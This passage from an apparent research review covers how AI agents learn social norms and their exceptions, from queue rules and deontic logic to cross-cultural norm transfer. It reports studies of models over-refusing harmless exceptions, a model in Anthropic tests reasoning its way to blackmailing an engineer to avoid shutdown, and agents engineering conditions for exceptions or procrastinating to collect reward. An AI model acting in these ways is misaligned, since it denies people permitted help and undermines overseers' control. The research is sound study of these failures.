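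The second rule was against interfering with a neighbour's property. The third, invented for the study, bans children at a summer camp from jumping into the pool "cannonball" style. In some cases the camp made this rule to keep splashes off the children's art, and in others to keep noise away from an art class. A small child who makes a big splash but no noise defeats the first purpose but not the second, although the ban is worded the same way in both. The pool cases are therefore the most direct test of whether a model uses a rule's purpose.

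Jin and colleagues also tried asking InstructGPT, an improved version of GPT-3, a series of questions before its final answer. The questions covered the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall if a model neglects either of the two answers.

| Method | Queue | Property | Pool | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 44.9 | 57.6 | 48.4 | 49.4 |
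| Always forbidding the violation | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 | 46.0 |
| InstructGPT | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| InstructGPT with the questions | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 | 64.5 |

The questions helped a lot with queues but only a little with the pool rule, where purpose mattered most. When Jin and colleagues scored the intermediate answers, InstructGPT did better than chance on who would gain and lose, but scored 36.6 on whether an act fitted the rule's purpose, below the 41.5 for random guessing. Without the questions, nearly all of InstructGPT's mistakes came from sticking to the rule.

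More capable models were still too strict when they had to make the decision themselves. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025), 13 models and 303 people decided whether to depart from a stated policy in ten scenarios, each with six versions that differed in the size of the violation. In one, a friend has asked for flour costing no more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. Of the people, 92.3% would buy it, and in another scenario 83.3% would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted on the pavement ahead.

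The models refused most exceptions, however small. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible, did so in 48. The red-light scenario was one of the two where models were most flexible, so they may recognise an emergency more readily than a trivial violation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models' answers to moral dilemmas can be almost all-or-nothing where people's are more evenly divided.

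### Training on explanations

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on people's answers to one scenario at a time. They trained some versions on yes-or-no answers alone and others on answers with explanations. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' refusal rates and people's.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
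| Answers only, tested on the same scenario | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Explanations, tested on the same scenario | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations helped GPT-4o much more than bare answers did, even though it received only 50 explanations per scenario, compared with 303 bare answers. For Gemini, which received 303 of each, bare answers worked slightly better. The transfer test used only models trained on explanations, so it can't show whether explanations transfer better than bare answers.

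Gemini also came closer to people's decisions on new scenarios than on the one it had trained on, which suggests that it hadn't mainly learned the purpose of one policy. It may instead have learned that small violations are usually acceptable and large ones aren't, a rule that works for both flour prices and delivery distances. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues ruled out that the models had simply learned to refuse less often, but a model that had learned this rule would also pass their check. That rule wouldn't help the shop robot distinguish a first-aid delivery from a catering order that overtakes the same number of people.

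Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training on examples alone with training on examples that include reasons, in a setting where the agent should hold firm. The tests are fictional situations in which a model can reach its goal or avoid being shut down by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with added instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. With these transcripts, the rate fell to about 3%. Repeating some of the comparisons with equal numbers of transcripts gave similar results.

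Conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice transferred further, even though the tests put the model itself in the dilemma and let it act. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice achieved the same improvement as 85 million tokens of the transcripts about temptation. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

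The quality of the explanations also mattered a great deal. The researchers had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without this step, misbehaviour stayed at 19%, even though the unrevised advice also came from a model instructed to follow the constitution.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of understanding the reasons behind a norm. The most effective added instructions told the assistant to respect established norms and leave final decisions to people, so training on the resulting transcripts may have taught deference as well as the reasons for it. Deference would help the shop robot at an ordinary queue but might delay its response when someone collapses.

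Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories that describe admirable AI characters' actions and the reasons for them. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers don't know whether the reasons in the stories caused the drop or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have the same effect. These are a company's tests of its own models, and they concern serious misconduct that almost everyone condemns, so they provide little evidence about norms that vary from shop to shop.

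### MoralReason

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) is a more explicit attempt to train a way of reasoning. An and Du wanted a model to learn an ethical framework from some dilemmas and apply it to others. They used three frameworks. A utilitarian looks for the action that produces the most good, a deontologist asks what duties apply, and a virtue ethicist asks what the action would show about a person's character.

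The study used 680 dilemmas from an earlier dataset, each with two possible actions and no clear answer. For every dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote out the reasoning under each of three ethical frameworks and chose an action, which gave 2,040 entries. In one dilemma, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two are to refuse.

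An and Du then kept only the 171 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed, using the first 119 for training and the last 50 for testing. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for each framework. At each step, the model wrote four answers to a dilemma, and the training algorithm made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward had two parts:

- The decision earned 3 points if it matched the framework's label, −1 if it didn't, and −3 if it was unclear.
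- The reasoning earned 0.3 points for each word on a list associated with the framework, up to a maximum of 2 points.

A wrong decision with plenty of the listed words therefore earned at most 1 point, while a correct decision with none of them earned 3, so the model couldn't score well on keywords alone. But the reward didn't depend on whether the reasoning made sense or led to the decision.

The test prompts didn't mention any framework. The table shows the alignment scores on the 50 unseen dilemmas.

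| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained as a utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained as a deontologist | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The utilitarian score rose by 0.757 and the deontological score by 0.450. Training on virtue ethics only lowered the virtue score, which An and Du attribute to the model's existing preference for that framework.

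These gains are hard to interpret because the scores are not shares of correct decisions. Let s_f be the share of a framework's preferred actions that the model chooses. The alignment score for framework f is

exp(s_f/τ) / Σ exp(s_g/τ),

where the sum runs over all three frameworks and τ is a constant. A small τ turns modest differences into large ones. For example, if τ is 0.1, a model that agrees with the utilitarian labels 70% of the time and with each of the others 30% of the time scores 0.965. The published scores require τ to be below about 0.24, because two shares can differ by at most 1. They show that the model's preferences shifted towards the utilitarian labels, but not how often it made the utilitarian choice.

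An and Du also reported each model's best score during training, measured on the test dilemmas. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then declined, so reporting the peak makes the gain look larger than a designer could expect on new dilemmas. All the dilemmas also come from the same dataset and share a format, so improving on the test dilemmas is a modest form of transfer.

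The bigger question is whether the model learned to reason as a utilitarian or to choose whichever option breaks a conventional rule. Either would produce the utilitarian label in the soldier's dilemma. An and Du don't report results for a model trained on decisions alone, so the experiment can't show that rewarding the reasoning helped. A better test would change a fact that matters under one framework, such as how many lives depend on the choice, and check whether the decision changes.

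### Reasons that don't drive decisions

A model can give a good reason and then act on something else. When DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge the flour purchase under two different ethical frameworks, it refused to spend the extra cent both times, and only its stated reason changed. When told to judge the purchase by its consequences, it said the friend might be upset. When told to reason from virtue, it said buying the flour could be "a minor breach of integrity".

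*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 cases in which a user asked for help evading a rule. The researchers designed most cases so that the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or the user had a good reason for an exception. The models discussed such defects or reasons in 57.5% of these cases but helped in only 24.6%. GPT-5.4 helped about as often when it reasoned before answering (9.7% of cases) as when it did not (9.9%).

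The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The language model that classified the responses found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. A model may also agree that a rule is unfair but refuse because evading it could be dangerous or illegal. However, models refused 59.6% of the requests that didn't call for dangerous knowledge.

A defender of training on reasons can reply that, in Anthropic's results, such training changed what models did as well as what they wrote. This may be enough for a designer, even if the written reasons don't cause each decision. But it doesn't show that the model will apply those reasons in a new situation. The camp rule suggests a way to check. A designer could tell the robot that a rope keeps customers away from a wet floor, then that it keeps them out of a private office, and ask each time whether the robot may cross once the floor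 is dry. If the answer is the same both times, the stated purpose isn't affecting the decision.

### One queue, several purposes

Recordings of a queue may not reveal its purpose any better than they reveal its reward function. People might queue to respect the order of arrival or to keep total waiting time low. When everyone in the queue has about the same amount to buy, both purposes lead to the same behaviour.

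Keeping to the order of a queue can conflict with saving time. Suppose a customer whose trolley takes 10 minutes to check out is ahead of a robot whose single item takes 1 minute. If the customer goes first, the two finish after 10 and 11 minutes, a total of 21. If the robot goes first, they finish after 1 and 11 minutes, a total of 12. A robot that believes the norm's purpose is to save time will push in front of every full trolley and regard this as following the norm.

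People can help by explaining what a norm is for, since recordings of silent shoppers don't include explanations. The designer can also ask them about cases where the likely purposes conflict, such as the robot behind the trolley. But members of a community may disagree about a norm's purpose or never have thought about it. Some details of a norm also have no purpose of their own. For example, keeping to one side of the aisle prevents collisions only if others keep to the same side, so the robot still has to find out which side people use.

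### Arguing for a violation

A robot that may make exceptions to a norm can also rationalize unjustified ones. It might argue, "The queue exists to serve people efficiently, and I take only a minute, so everyone is better off if I go first," which seems to follow from the norm's purpose. If a norm model accepts such arguments, training will reward the robot for finding ones that permit shortcuts, just as it rewards routes that the model wrongly accepts.

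Kutasov and colleagues quote a model's reasoning in a blackmail test. The model's goal was to serve American interests, and it had learned that the company was about to shut it down. It reasoned that a shutdown would end its ability to serve those interests, acknowledged that using an engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, and decided to do it anyway. After training on the advice data, a model in the same situation rejected blackmail because having a goal doesn't justify every means of reaching it. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

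People who want an exception to a norm can also supply the argument for it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that adding details about consequences, feelings or relationships shifted most models towards breaking rules. The shift was close to zero for cheating but much larger for breaking promises. Some of these shifts may be correct, since people make exceptions too, but a customer in a hurry could exploit the same tendency by telling the robot a sad story.

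Universalization offers some protection against the robot's argument, which fails because a customer with a full trolley might never be served if everyone with a small order went first. But the result depends on how the robot describes its situation. If it considers only robots delivering one battery at closing time, the group is so small that letting them all push in would harm almost nobody. A safer design keeps the ordinary rule as the default and allows an exception only for facts that someone else can verify, such as a person lying on the floor. For less urgent cases, the robot can ask the people in the queue.

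Tests should therefore include both justified exceptions and bad excuses. The experiment on stated policies mostly measured whether models were too strict, and Anthropic's tests measured whether they gave in to temptation. Pattison and colleagues tested both defective and valid rules. Grok 4 helped users evade defective rules most often, in 58.0% of cases, but it also helped them evade valid rules in 33.5%. No model frequently helped users evade defective rules while rarely helping them evade valid ones.

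## Norms written as logical rules

A designer who already knows a norm can write it as a rule with explicit exceptions. For the queue, the rule might be "don't ask to be served while someone who arrived earlier is still waiting, unless there is an emergency". In the two mirror-image branches, a learned reward for turning left made the robot push in. The rule gives the right answer in both because it depends on who arrived first, not on walls, positions or directions.

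A reward could have the same advantage if it used sufficiently abstract inputs, such as the number of earlier arrivals still waiting. A logical rule also makes it easier to express exceptions, the required order of events, and what to do after a violation. People can read and correct the rule. But using it requires deciding in every situation whether terms such as "waiting" and "emergency" apply, a step researchers call *grounding*.

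### Obligations and time

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), write O(p|q) for "p is obligatory when q holds" and F(p|q) for "p is forbidden when q holds". P(p|q) is an explicit permission, which creates an exception to a prohibition. Let *ask* mean that the robot asks to be served, and *earlier* that someone who arrived before it is still waiting. The queue norm is then

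F(ask | earlier), with the exception P(ask | earlier ∧ emergency),

where ∧ means "and".

Some duties arise only after an agent has broken another. For example, a robot that has pushed in should go to the end of the queue. Logicians call these *contrary-to-duty obligations*. A method that covers only compliant behaviour can't handle them, because it doesn't specify what a robot should do after breaking a rule.

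*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes sequences of states. It adds four main operators to ordinary logic: □p means that p is true at every step, ♢p that it is true at some step, ○p that it is true at the next step, and p U q that p stays true until q becomes true. Without its exception, the queue norm is

□(earlier → ¬ask),

or "at every step, if someone who arrived earlier is waiting, the robot does not ask". LTL can also express order. The formula ♢(pick up ∧ (¬pay U leave)) describes a robot that picks something up and leaves without paying.

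An LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence, but an obligation stays in force after someone breaks it. Once the robot has pushed in, □(earlier → ¬ask) is false for the rest of the day, however often the robot pushes in again. Neufeld and colleagues therefore write formulas that describe violations. For the queue norm with its exception, the formula would be ♢(earlier ∧ ask ∧ ¬emergency), and the check restarts after each violation.

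### The same norms in a store and a factory yard

In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) wrote three norms for a simulated store. A Buyer must get the Goods, must pay at the PayPlace, and must get the Goods before paying. The researchers grounded these norms by hand, assigning a robot called Robby as the Buyer and a battery as the Goods. Robby received 1 point once it had fulfilled all three norms, minus a small penalty for each step, and learned by trial and error how to earn it.

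The store sold 13 items, and a full description of what Robby observed took 162 numbers. Tomic and colleagues also tried a 39-number description that gave details only for objects that had a role in the norms. Only one of ten training runs succeeded with the full description, but nearly all did with the shorter one.

The shorter description also made the policy reusable, because Robby had learned to fetch "the Goods" rather than the battery in particular. When the researchers changed the Goods to a drill, Robby fetched and paid for it without the retraining that a policy trained on the full description would have needed.

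They then moved the policy to a factory yard, where a slower robot called Forky had to take a box from a conveyor belt to a container. The box became the Goods, lifting replaced getting, and leaving the box at the container's hatch replaced paying. Forky lifted the right box and reached the hatch in most episodes without any training in the yard. A policy trained from scratch there achieved nothing significant in 4 million steps.

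This is direct evidence that a policy trained on abstract norms can work in a new environment. However, the two tasks share little more than fetching an object and taking it somewhere. The researchers also told Forky which box was the Goods, and working this out from its camera would have been harder.

### A supervisor that checks each action

In 2021, Emery Neufeld and others introduced the *normative supervisor*, which can be added to an agent that has already learned its task. At each step, the supervisor combines the norms with a list of facts about the current state. It then uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules, to determine which actions are forbidden, and the agent chooses the best of the remaining actions. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor allows those that break the fewest norms or the least important ones.

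The supervisor uses *defeasible* rules, which hold unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides them. It also uses "counts as" rules, which define abstract terms through more concrete ones. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) tested these rules in a small version of Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat ghosts for extra points. Pac-Man's only duty was to be benevolent. Under the "counts as" rules, eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person, and eating a person counted as not being benevolent.

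Neufeld also used the theorem prover during training, when the agent received a penalty for every forbidden action. The table shows the results over 1,000 test games.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game alone | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Same agent, supervised during play | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
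| Trained with penalties and supervised | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Supervision alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had not learned to win without eating ghosts. Neufeld compares this to a car that has to turn back because it detects only at the entrance that a road is private. Penalties during training taught the agent better routes, and the supervisor then caught nearly all the remaining violations. The maze had only 15 cells and one ghost, so the figures may not hold for larger problems.

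The penalties also couldn't represent contrary-to-duty obligations properly. Suppose the shop robot must join the queue, and if it doesn't, it must at least ask the people waiting to let it through. Because the robot can take only one action at a time, the duty to join the queue forbids all other actions. The robot therefore gets the same penalty for asking as for pushing in without asking.

### A separate penalty for each norm

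*Normative restraining bolts*, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, give each violation formula its own penalty. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of how close the agent is to a violation. For the rule about paying, the automaton changes state when the robot picks something up and reaches its final state if the robot leaves without paying. The agent observes the states of all the automata and learns from the reward

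R′ = R − Σ r_i,

where R is the task reward, r_i is the penalty for norm i, and the sum runs over the norms that the agent violates at that step. The automaton then resets so that it can detect further violations. A contrary-to-duty obligation has its own formula and penalty, so a robot that has pushed in still has a reason to go to the end of the queue.

An earlier version rewarded compliance instead of penalising violations. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by two of the researchers behind the normative version, explains the problem. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a robot rewarded for following the queue norm would also earn points in an empty shop, and might delay its delivery to collect more. The researchers found scenarios in which the agent either procrastinated in this way or ignored the norm, whatever the size of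 the reward.

Designers had to find suitable penalties by trial and error, which was especially hard when norms conflicted. *Ordered* normative restraining bolts rank the norms and treat each as a separate objective. An algorithm then calculates penalties that make an optimal agent violate the norms as little as possible, starting with the highest-ranked one. In one test, an agent had to reach a market by a deadline and avoid dangerous areas, with the deadline ranked higher. It crossed a dangerous area once, because it couldn't otherwise leave its starting point, but avoided a second crossing that would have earned it more.

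Neufeld and colleagues point out two drawbacks of the ordered version. Finding the penalties for two norms in a small environment took up to 256 GB of memory. A strict ranking can also make an agent useless. If avoiding collisions is a car's highest-ranked norm, the car will stay in the garage, since every trip carries some risk.

Their deep learning version searches for penalty values by training agents with different ones and comparing the results. It allows a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm to outweigh a small loss on a higher-ranked one. In a larger Pac-Man maze, agents without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game, while agents forbidden to eat ghosts ate fewer than 0.01. The ban also lowered the average score from about 1,500 to about 850, since eating ghosts earns points.

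The researchers also gave Pac-Man a conflicting duty to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and this duty took priority over the ban. Agents trained with PPO missed this deadline in only 3.6% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one required. In another version, Pac-Man had to give up a turn after eating a ghost, and agents almost always did. Agents trained with a deep Q-network handled the basic conflict badly, missing the deadline in 41% of games and winning only 18%.

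### What has to be retrained

The table shows what a designer has to do after a change. Only Tomic and colleagues moved a trained agent to a new environment, so most of the other entries are inferred from how the methods work.

| Method | New norm | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Tomic and colleagues | Retrain the policy | Reassign the roles; the policy may still work |
| Supervisor | Add the rule; performance may suffer without retraining | Keep the rules; retrain the task policy if necessary |
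| Normative restraining bolts, including the deep version | Retrain, possibly with new penalties | Keep the formulas; retrain the policy |
| Ordered version | Switch known norms on or off; train for a new one | Keep the formulas and ranking; retrain the policy |

In each case, the written norm can stay the same in a new environment even if the policy has to be retrained, so a logical rule can transfer as a norm objective even when the agent's behaviour doesn't. Retraining can take a lot of computation. Neufeld and colleagues tested 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms and trained five policies for each combination. The longest training runs took about 5 hours on one processor core. At that rate, the 500 runs for one set of norms would take about 2,500 hours.

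### Learning rules from behaviour

All these methods require someone to write the norms down first. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes work by Kasenberg and Scheutz that learns from demonstrations instead. One of their methods expresses norms in temporal logic and estimates how important each one is by finding the weights that would make an ideal norm-follower behave as much like the demonstrators as possible. A later method infers the formulas themselves, which are easier to check and to apply in new environments than a learned reward.

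A readable formula can still be wrong about situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. If no emergency occurred in the recordings of shoppers, the queue rule fits the recordings equally well with or without its exception for emergencies. A preference for simple formulas would select the version without the exception. Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to each candidate rule, would also need evidence from outside these recordings to tell the two versions apart.

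Alcaraz criticises most earlier methods because they learn a norm without separating it from the context in which it applies. His algorithm, ARIA, starts with a known norm and searches behavioural data for its exceptions. It represents them as a graph of arguments that defeat one another. In the shop, "the robot is carrying a first-aid kit" could defeat the ban on going to the front. "The kit is going to a shelf for sale" could then defeat that exception, restoring the ban.

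Looking for exceptions in this way is a form of *norm mining*, which means extracting norms from data. Alcaraz measured ARIA's accuracy on standard classification datasets, where each case already has a list of attributes. A robot would first have to extract those attributes from what it sees. Alcaraz also cites evidence that people hold humans and artificial agents to different moral standards, so even a correctly learned exception for shoppers may not apply to robots.

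### Brittle rules and convenient exceptions

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that rules written in advance are brittle in ambiguous or new contexts. They instead propose training agents to have stable dispositions, such as honesty, that persist when incentives and partners change, but they don't test this. A rule without exceptions does fail in the way they describe, since it would keep the robot waiting in the queue while a diabetic customer urgently needed juice.

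Defeasible rules partly answer this objection. The designer can add a permission for emergencies without rewriting the queue norm, which still applies the rest of the time. A sufficiently abstract exception can also cover cases nobody listed, such as a customer choking on a free sample. But if an unforeseen case needs an exception and none of the existing ones covers it, a defeasible rule can't supply a new one.

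Learned dispositions don't clearly solve this problem, because they also depend on what the agent encountered in training. Ghasemi and Crowley's proposed design still keeps some fixed rules. A filter first enforces constraints the agent may never break, and a learned component then decides how to act within them.

Exceptions also allow *norm avoidance*, in which an agent deliberately creates the conditions for an exception. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, becomes late, and is then allowed to speed. If the shop robot may skip the queue when its battery is low, it could drive in circles until the battery runs down. Neither agent violates its norm, so penalising violations doesn't prevent this behaviour.

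Alcaraz tested three approaches in six small cases. Each extends existing agents with extra estimates meant to steer them away from norm avoidance. Agents using them behaved correctly in four, five and six cases respectively, while the policy that simply maximised reward did so in one. The approaches cover only exceptions for which the agent is responsible, so two robots could still create exceptions for each other. For example, one could block the permitted route so that the other could take a forbidden shortcut.

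### Deciding whether the terms apply

Even a perfect rule is useful only if the robot recognises when its terms apply. Neufeld and colleagues ground these terms with a *labelling function* L(s), which lists the statements that are true in state s. They assume that this function is given and suggest that a system for detecting objects in images could provide it. They warn that errors in the function would lead to unjustified penalties and missed violations. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 98 moral dilemmas, also avoids the grounding problem because its simulated environments report which morally relevant events have occurred. Experiments like these show how well agents follow rules when the grounding is correct.

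In a real shop, the labelling function would probably be a learned model, which can fail in the same ways as a learned norm reward. Suppose a detector has learned to recognise waiting customers from recordings of people standing in line. In a shop where customers ask who is last and then sit down, the rule about earlier arrivals is still correct, but the detector finds nobody waiting, so the robot goes straight to the counter. A theorem prover would confirm that the robot had followed the rule, because the proof relies on the detector's output.

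Small errors also add up when a rule has several terms. If a rule has four terms and the robot judges each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right in 81% of cases. If accuracy falls to 80% per term in a new shop, that figure drops to 41%. Training can also lead the robot to exploit the detector's mistakes, as it can with a learned norm reward.

The Pac-Man experiments show a mild form of this difficulty. One set of norms allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. Deep Q-network agents that learned from images ate about 0.10 orange ghosts per game, compared with 0.05 for those given a list of features. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the ghosts' colours, which become very pale when the ghosts are scared and can be eaten. The penalties in this experiment came from correct labels, so a robot that also learned its labels from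 images might do worse. Trouble with grounding may also explain why the planners in *NormAct* often failed to queue even when told not to cut in line.

Rules written in more abstract terms apply in more places, but the terms are harder to connect to what a robot observes. "Be considerate" is good advice in every shop, but the robot has to work out what it means in each one. "Counts as" rules can break such a term down into simpler ones, but the robot still has to recognise the simplest terms from observations. Some of these judgments also depend on the community's norms. If a customer leaves her basket in the queue while she fetches milk, the robot may see this clearly and still need to know the local custom to judge whether she counts as waiting.

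Still, separating the rule from its grounding makes failures easier to diagnose and repair. When the robot pushes into a queue, the designer can check whether it failed to recognise that someone was waiting, the rule had the wrong exception, or the policy broke the rule despite the penalty. Before opening a new branch, the designer could show its customers short clips and ask who is waiting. If the detector's answers differ from theirs, the designer could retrain the detector alone.

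## Carrying norms from one culture to another

Retraining the detector helps if the new branch's customers follow the same rule as the old ones and only show it differently. But they may follow a different rule. For example, customers in one country may expect an elderly latecomer to go to the front, while those in another expect her to wait like everyone else.

A designer who has learned norms from one group has to ask separately whether the norm objective still describes that group in a new environment and whether it suits another group. Even if the objective still describes the first group well, that is little evidence that it suits another.

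### Learning generosity from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the first question with 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The participants played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a cooking video game. In each 60-second round, a player earned 10 points for every onion soup they delivered. In the first round, the player's onions were close to the stove, while a second chef had to walk much further for onions. The second chef, secretly a computer program, asked for help whenever it passed the counter between the two kitchens empty-handed. The player could leave an onion there, but this took time away from making soup.

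In this round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. The researchers had predicted that Latino participants would give away more, because earlier work describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivistic.

They then extracted 2,958 short paths from the recordings of the first round. Each path began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in their own pot or on the shared counter. Only 476 paths ended on the counter. An IRL algorithm learned one reward function from each group's paths. Both functions assigned a high value to onions in the player's own pot, but the one learned from Latino participants assigned more value to the other chef having an onion.

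To test these rewards in new environments, Oliveira and colleagues rearranged the kitchen in six ways. Sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking it in three of the new layouts, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. Without any retraining, the researchers calculated a sharing ratio for each reward:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing / average reward per step when cooking,

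after rescaling the rewards. The ratio was higher for the reward learned from Latino participants in all six layouts, as it had been in the original kitchen.

This is evidence that the learned rewards kept their order in new layouts, but the ratio doesn't measure how many onions an agent gives away. Rewards with ratios of 0.6 and 0.8 would both give more per step for cooking than for sharing, so agents trained on them might never share. The ratio also doesn't account for the length of a path, although an agent maximises its total reward. The University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, announced that the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions, but the only results the paper gives for the agents' behaviour in the game are the ratios and one example path for each group.

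The researchers scored the same two reward functions in all six layouts, so the six results aren't independent confirmations. The experiment also can't show whether either reward function still matched its group in the new layouts, because no participants played in them.

### From onions to donations

A second test moved the learned rewards to a different task. One agent started with 5 units of money and another with 2. Both had random expenses at each of 100 steps, and the first agent occasionally received much larger payments. At every step, the first agent could keep its money or donate 1 unit.

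The reward's 18 inputs, such as the player's position relative to the stove, have no meaning in this task, so the researchers translated two of them by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", and "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". They kept the learned values of these two features and added a 1-point penalty whenever the agent's own balance reached zero.

| Source of the reward | Value of having money | Value of the other agent having money |
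|---|---|---|
| Paths without sharing | 1 | 0 |
| White participants | 1 | 0.08 |
| Latino participants | 1 | 0.27 |
| Paths with sharing only | 1 | 1 |

The researchers trained a new policy on each reward, and the agent with the Latino participants' values donated more often than the one with the White participants' values.

Once the researchers had translated the features, this result was almost guaranteed. The two agents had identical rewards except for the value of the other agent having money, which was 0.08 for one and 0.27 for the other. The agent with 0.27 gains more from keeping the other agent in funds for longer, so with perfect training it can't leave the other agent without money for longer than the agent with 0.08 does. The test shows that a reward can be useful in a new task after someone has identified what the two tasks have in common. For norms, that is often the hardest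 part, and here the researchers did it themselves.

The test also can't show that the agents donated as their groups would, because no participants played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues suggest this comparison for future research and cite an earlier study as a reason to expect surprising results. In that study, Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The same people may therefore be more or less generous depending on which of their norms a task brings to mind.

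### How much of the difference comes from culture

The difference between the groups was small compared with the differences within them. The group averages were only 0.10 onions per soup apart, while the standard deviation was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants. The reported test statistic implies that group membership explained about 4% of the variation. In the study's preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) reported that gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation together explained only 8%.

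Gender may explain some of the difference between the learned rewards. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. The groups still differed after the researchers controlled for gender, but the IRL algorithm learned from each group's paths without that adjustment. The reward meant to represent White Americans may therefore partly reflect that group's higher share of women.

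Recent experience also affected how much participants shared. In the second round, they switched kitchens, and half of them received onions from the other chef. Those participants roughly doubled their own sharing in the third round, while the others hardly changed. By then, the difference between the two ethnic groups was no longer statistically significant. If a minute of being helped can have this much effect, a reward learned from a single round may reflect how people were recently treated as well as their culture.

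The game also may not have involved a norm. Oliveira and colleagues recorded what people did, not what they thought others expected of them. On Bicchieri's account, people who share because they feel generous aren't following a social norm, even if everyone in their group shares. The experiment shows that IRL can pick up a difference in average behaviour between two groups in one country. It doesn't answer the second question, because neither group judged an agent trained on the other group's behaviour.

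### What language models know about other countries

A designer could try to answer the second question by asking a language model what people in another country expect. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The norms came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and GPT-4 wrote the stories, which don't mention where they take place. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party. The norm given for Egypt is to leave a little food, so the correct answer there is that his behaviour was unacceptable.

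The models had to answer yes, no or neutral with different amounts of help.

| Information given | Three best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51% to 56% | Not tested |
| Country and a general value, such as respect for the host | 59% to 63% | 91.6% |
| The specific rule | 71.3% to 87.6% | 95.6% |

The comparison in the second row favours people, because graduate students from India, China and South Korea answered a few questions about their own countries, while the models had to cover all 75. The best-performing models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from African and Islamic countries. They were also worse at recognising violations than good manners. In the last row, giving a model the local rule helped much more than naming the country. All of these models are now old, but that result may also hold for newer ones.

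Newer models still distinguish poorly between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used the survey of everyday norms in 90 societies, whose participants rated 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked to estimate the average rating in each society, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

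All four models underestimated how much societies differ. The spread of their estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. Suppose people in one country rate letting a friend join them in a queue at −0.4, which is slightly inappropriate, and people in another rate it at 1.6. A model that gets the midpoint right but halves the difference will estimate 0.1 and 1.1, so a robot that relies on it will treat the behaviour as acceptable in both countries.

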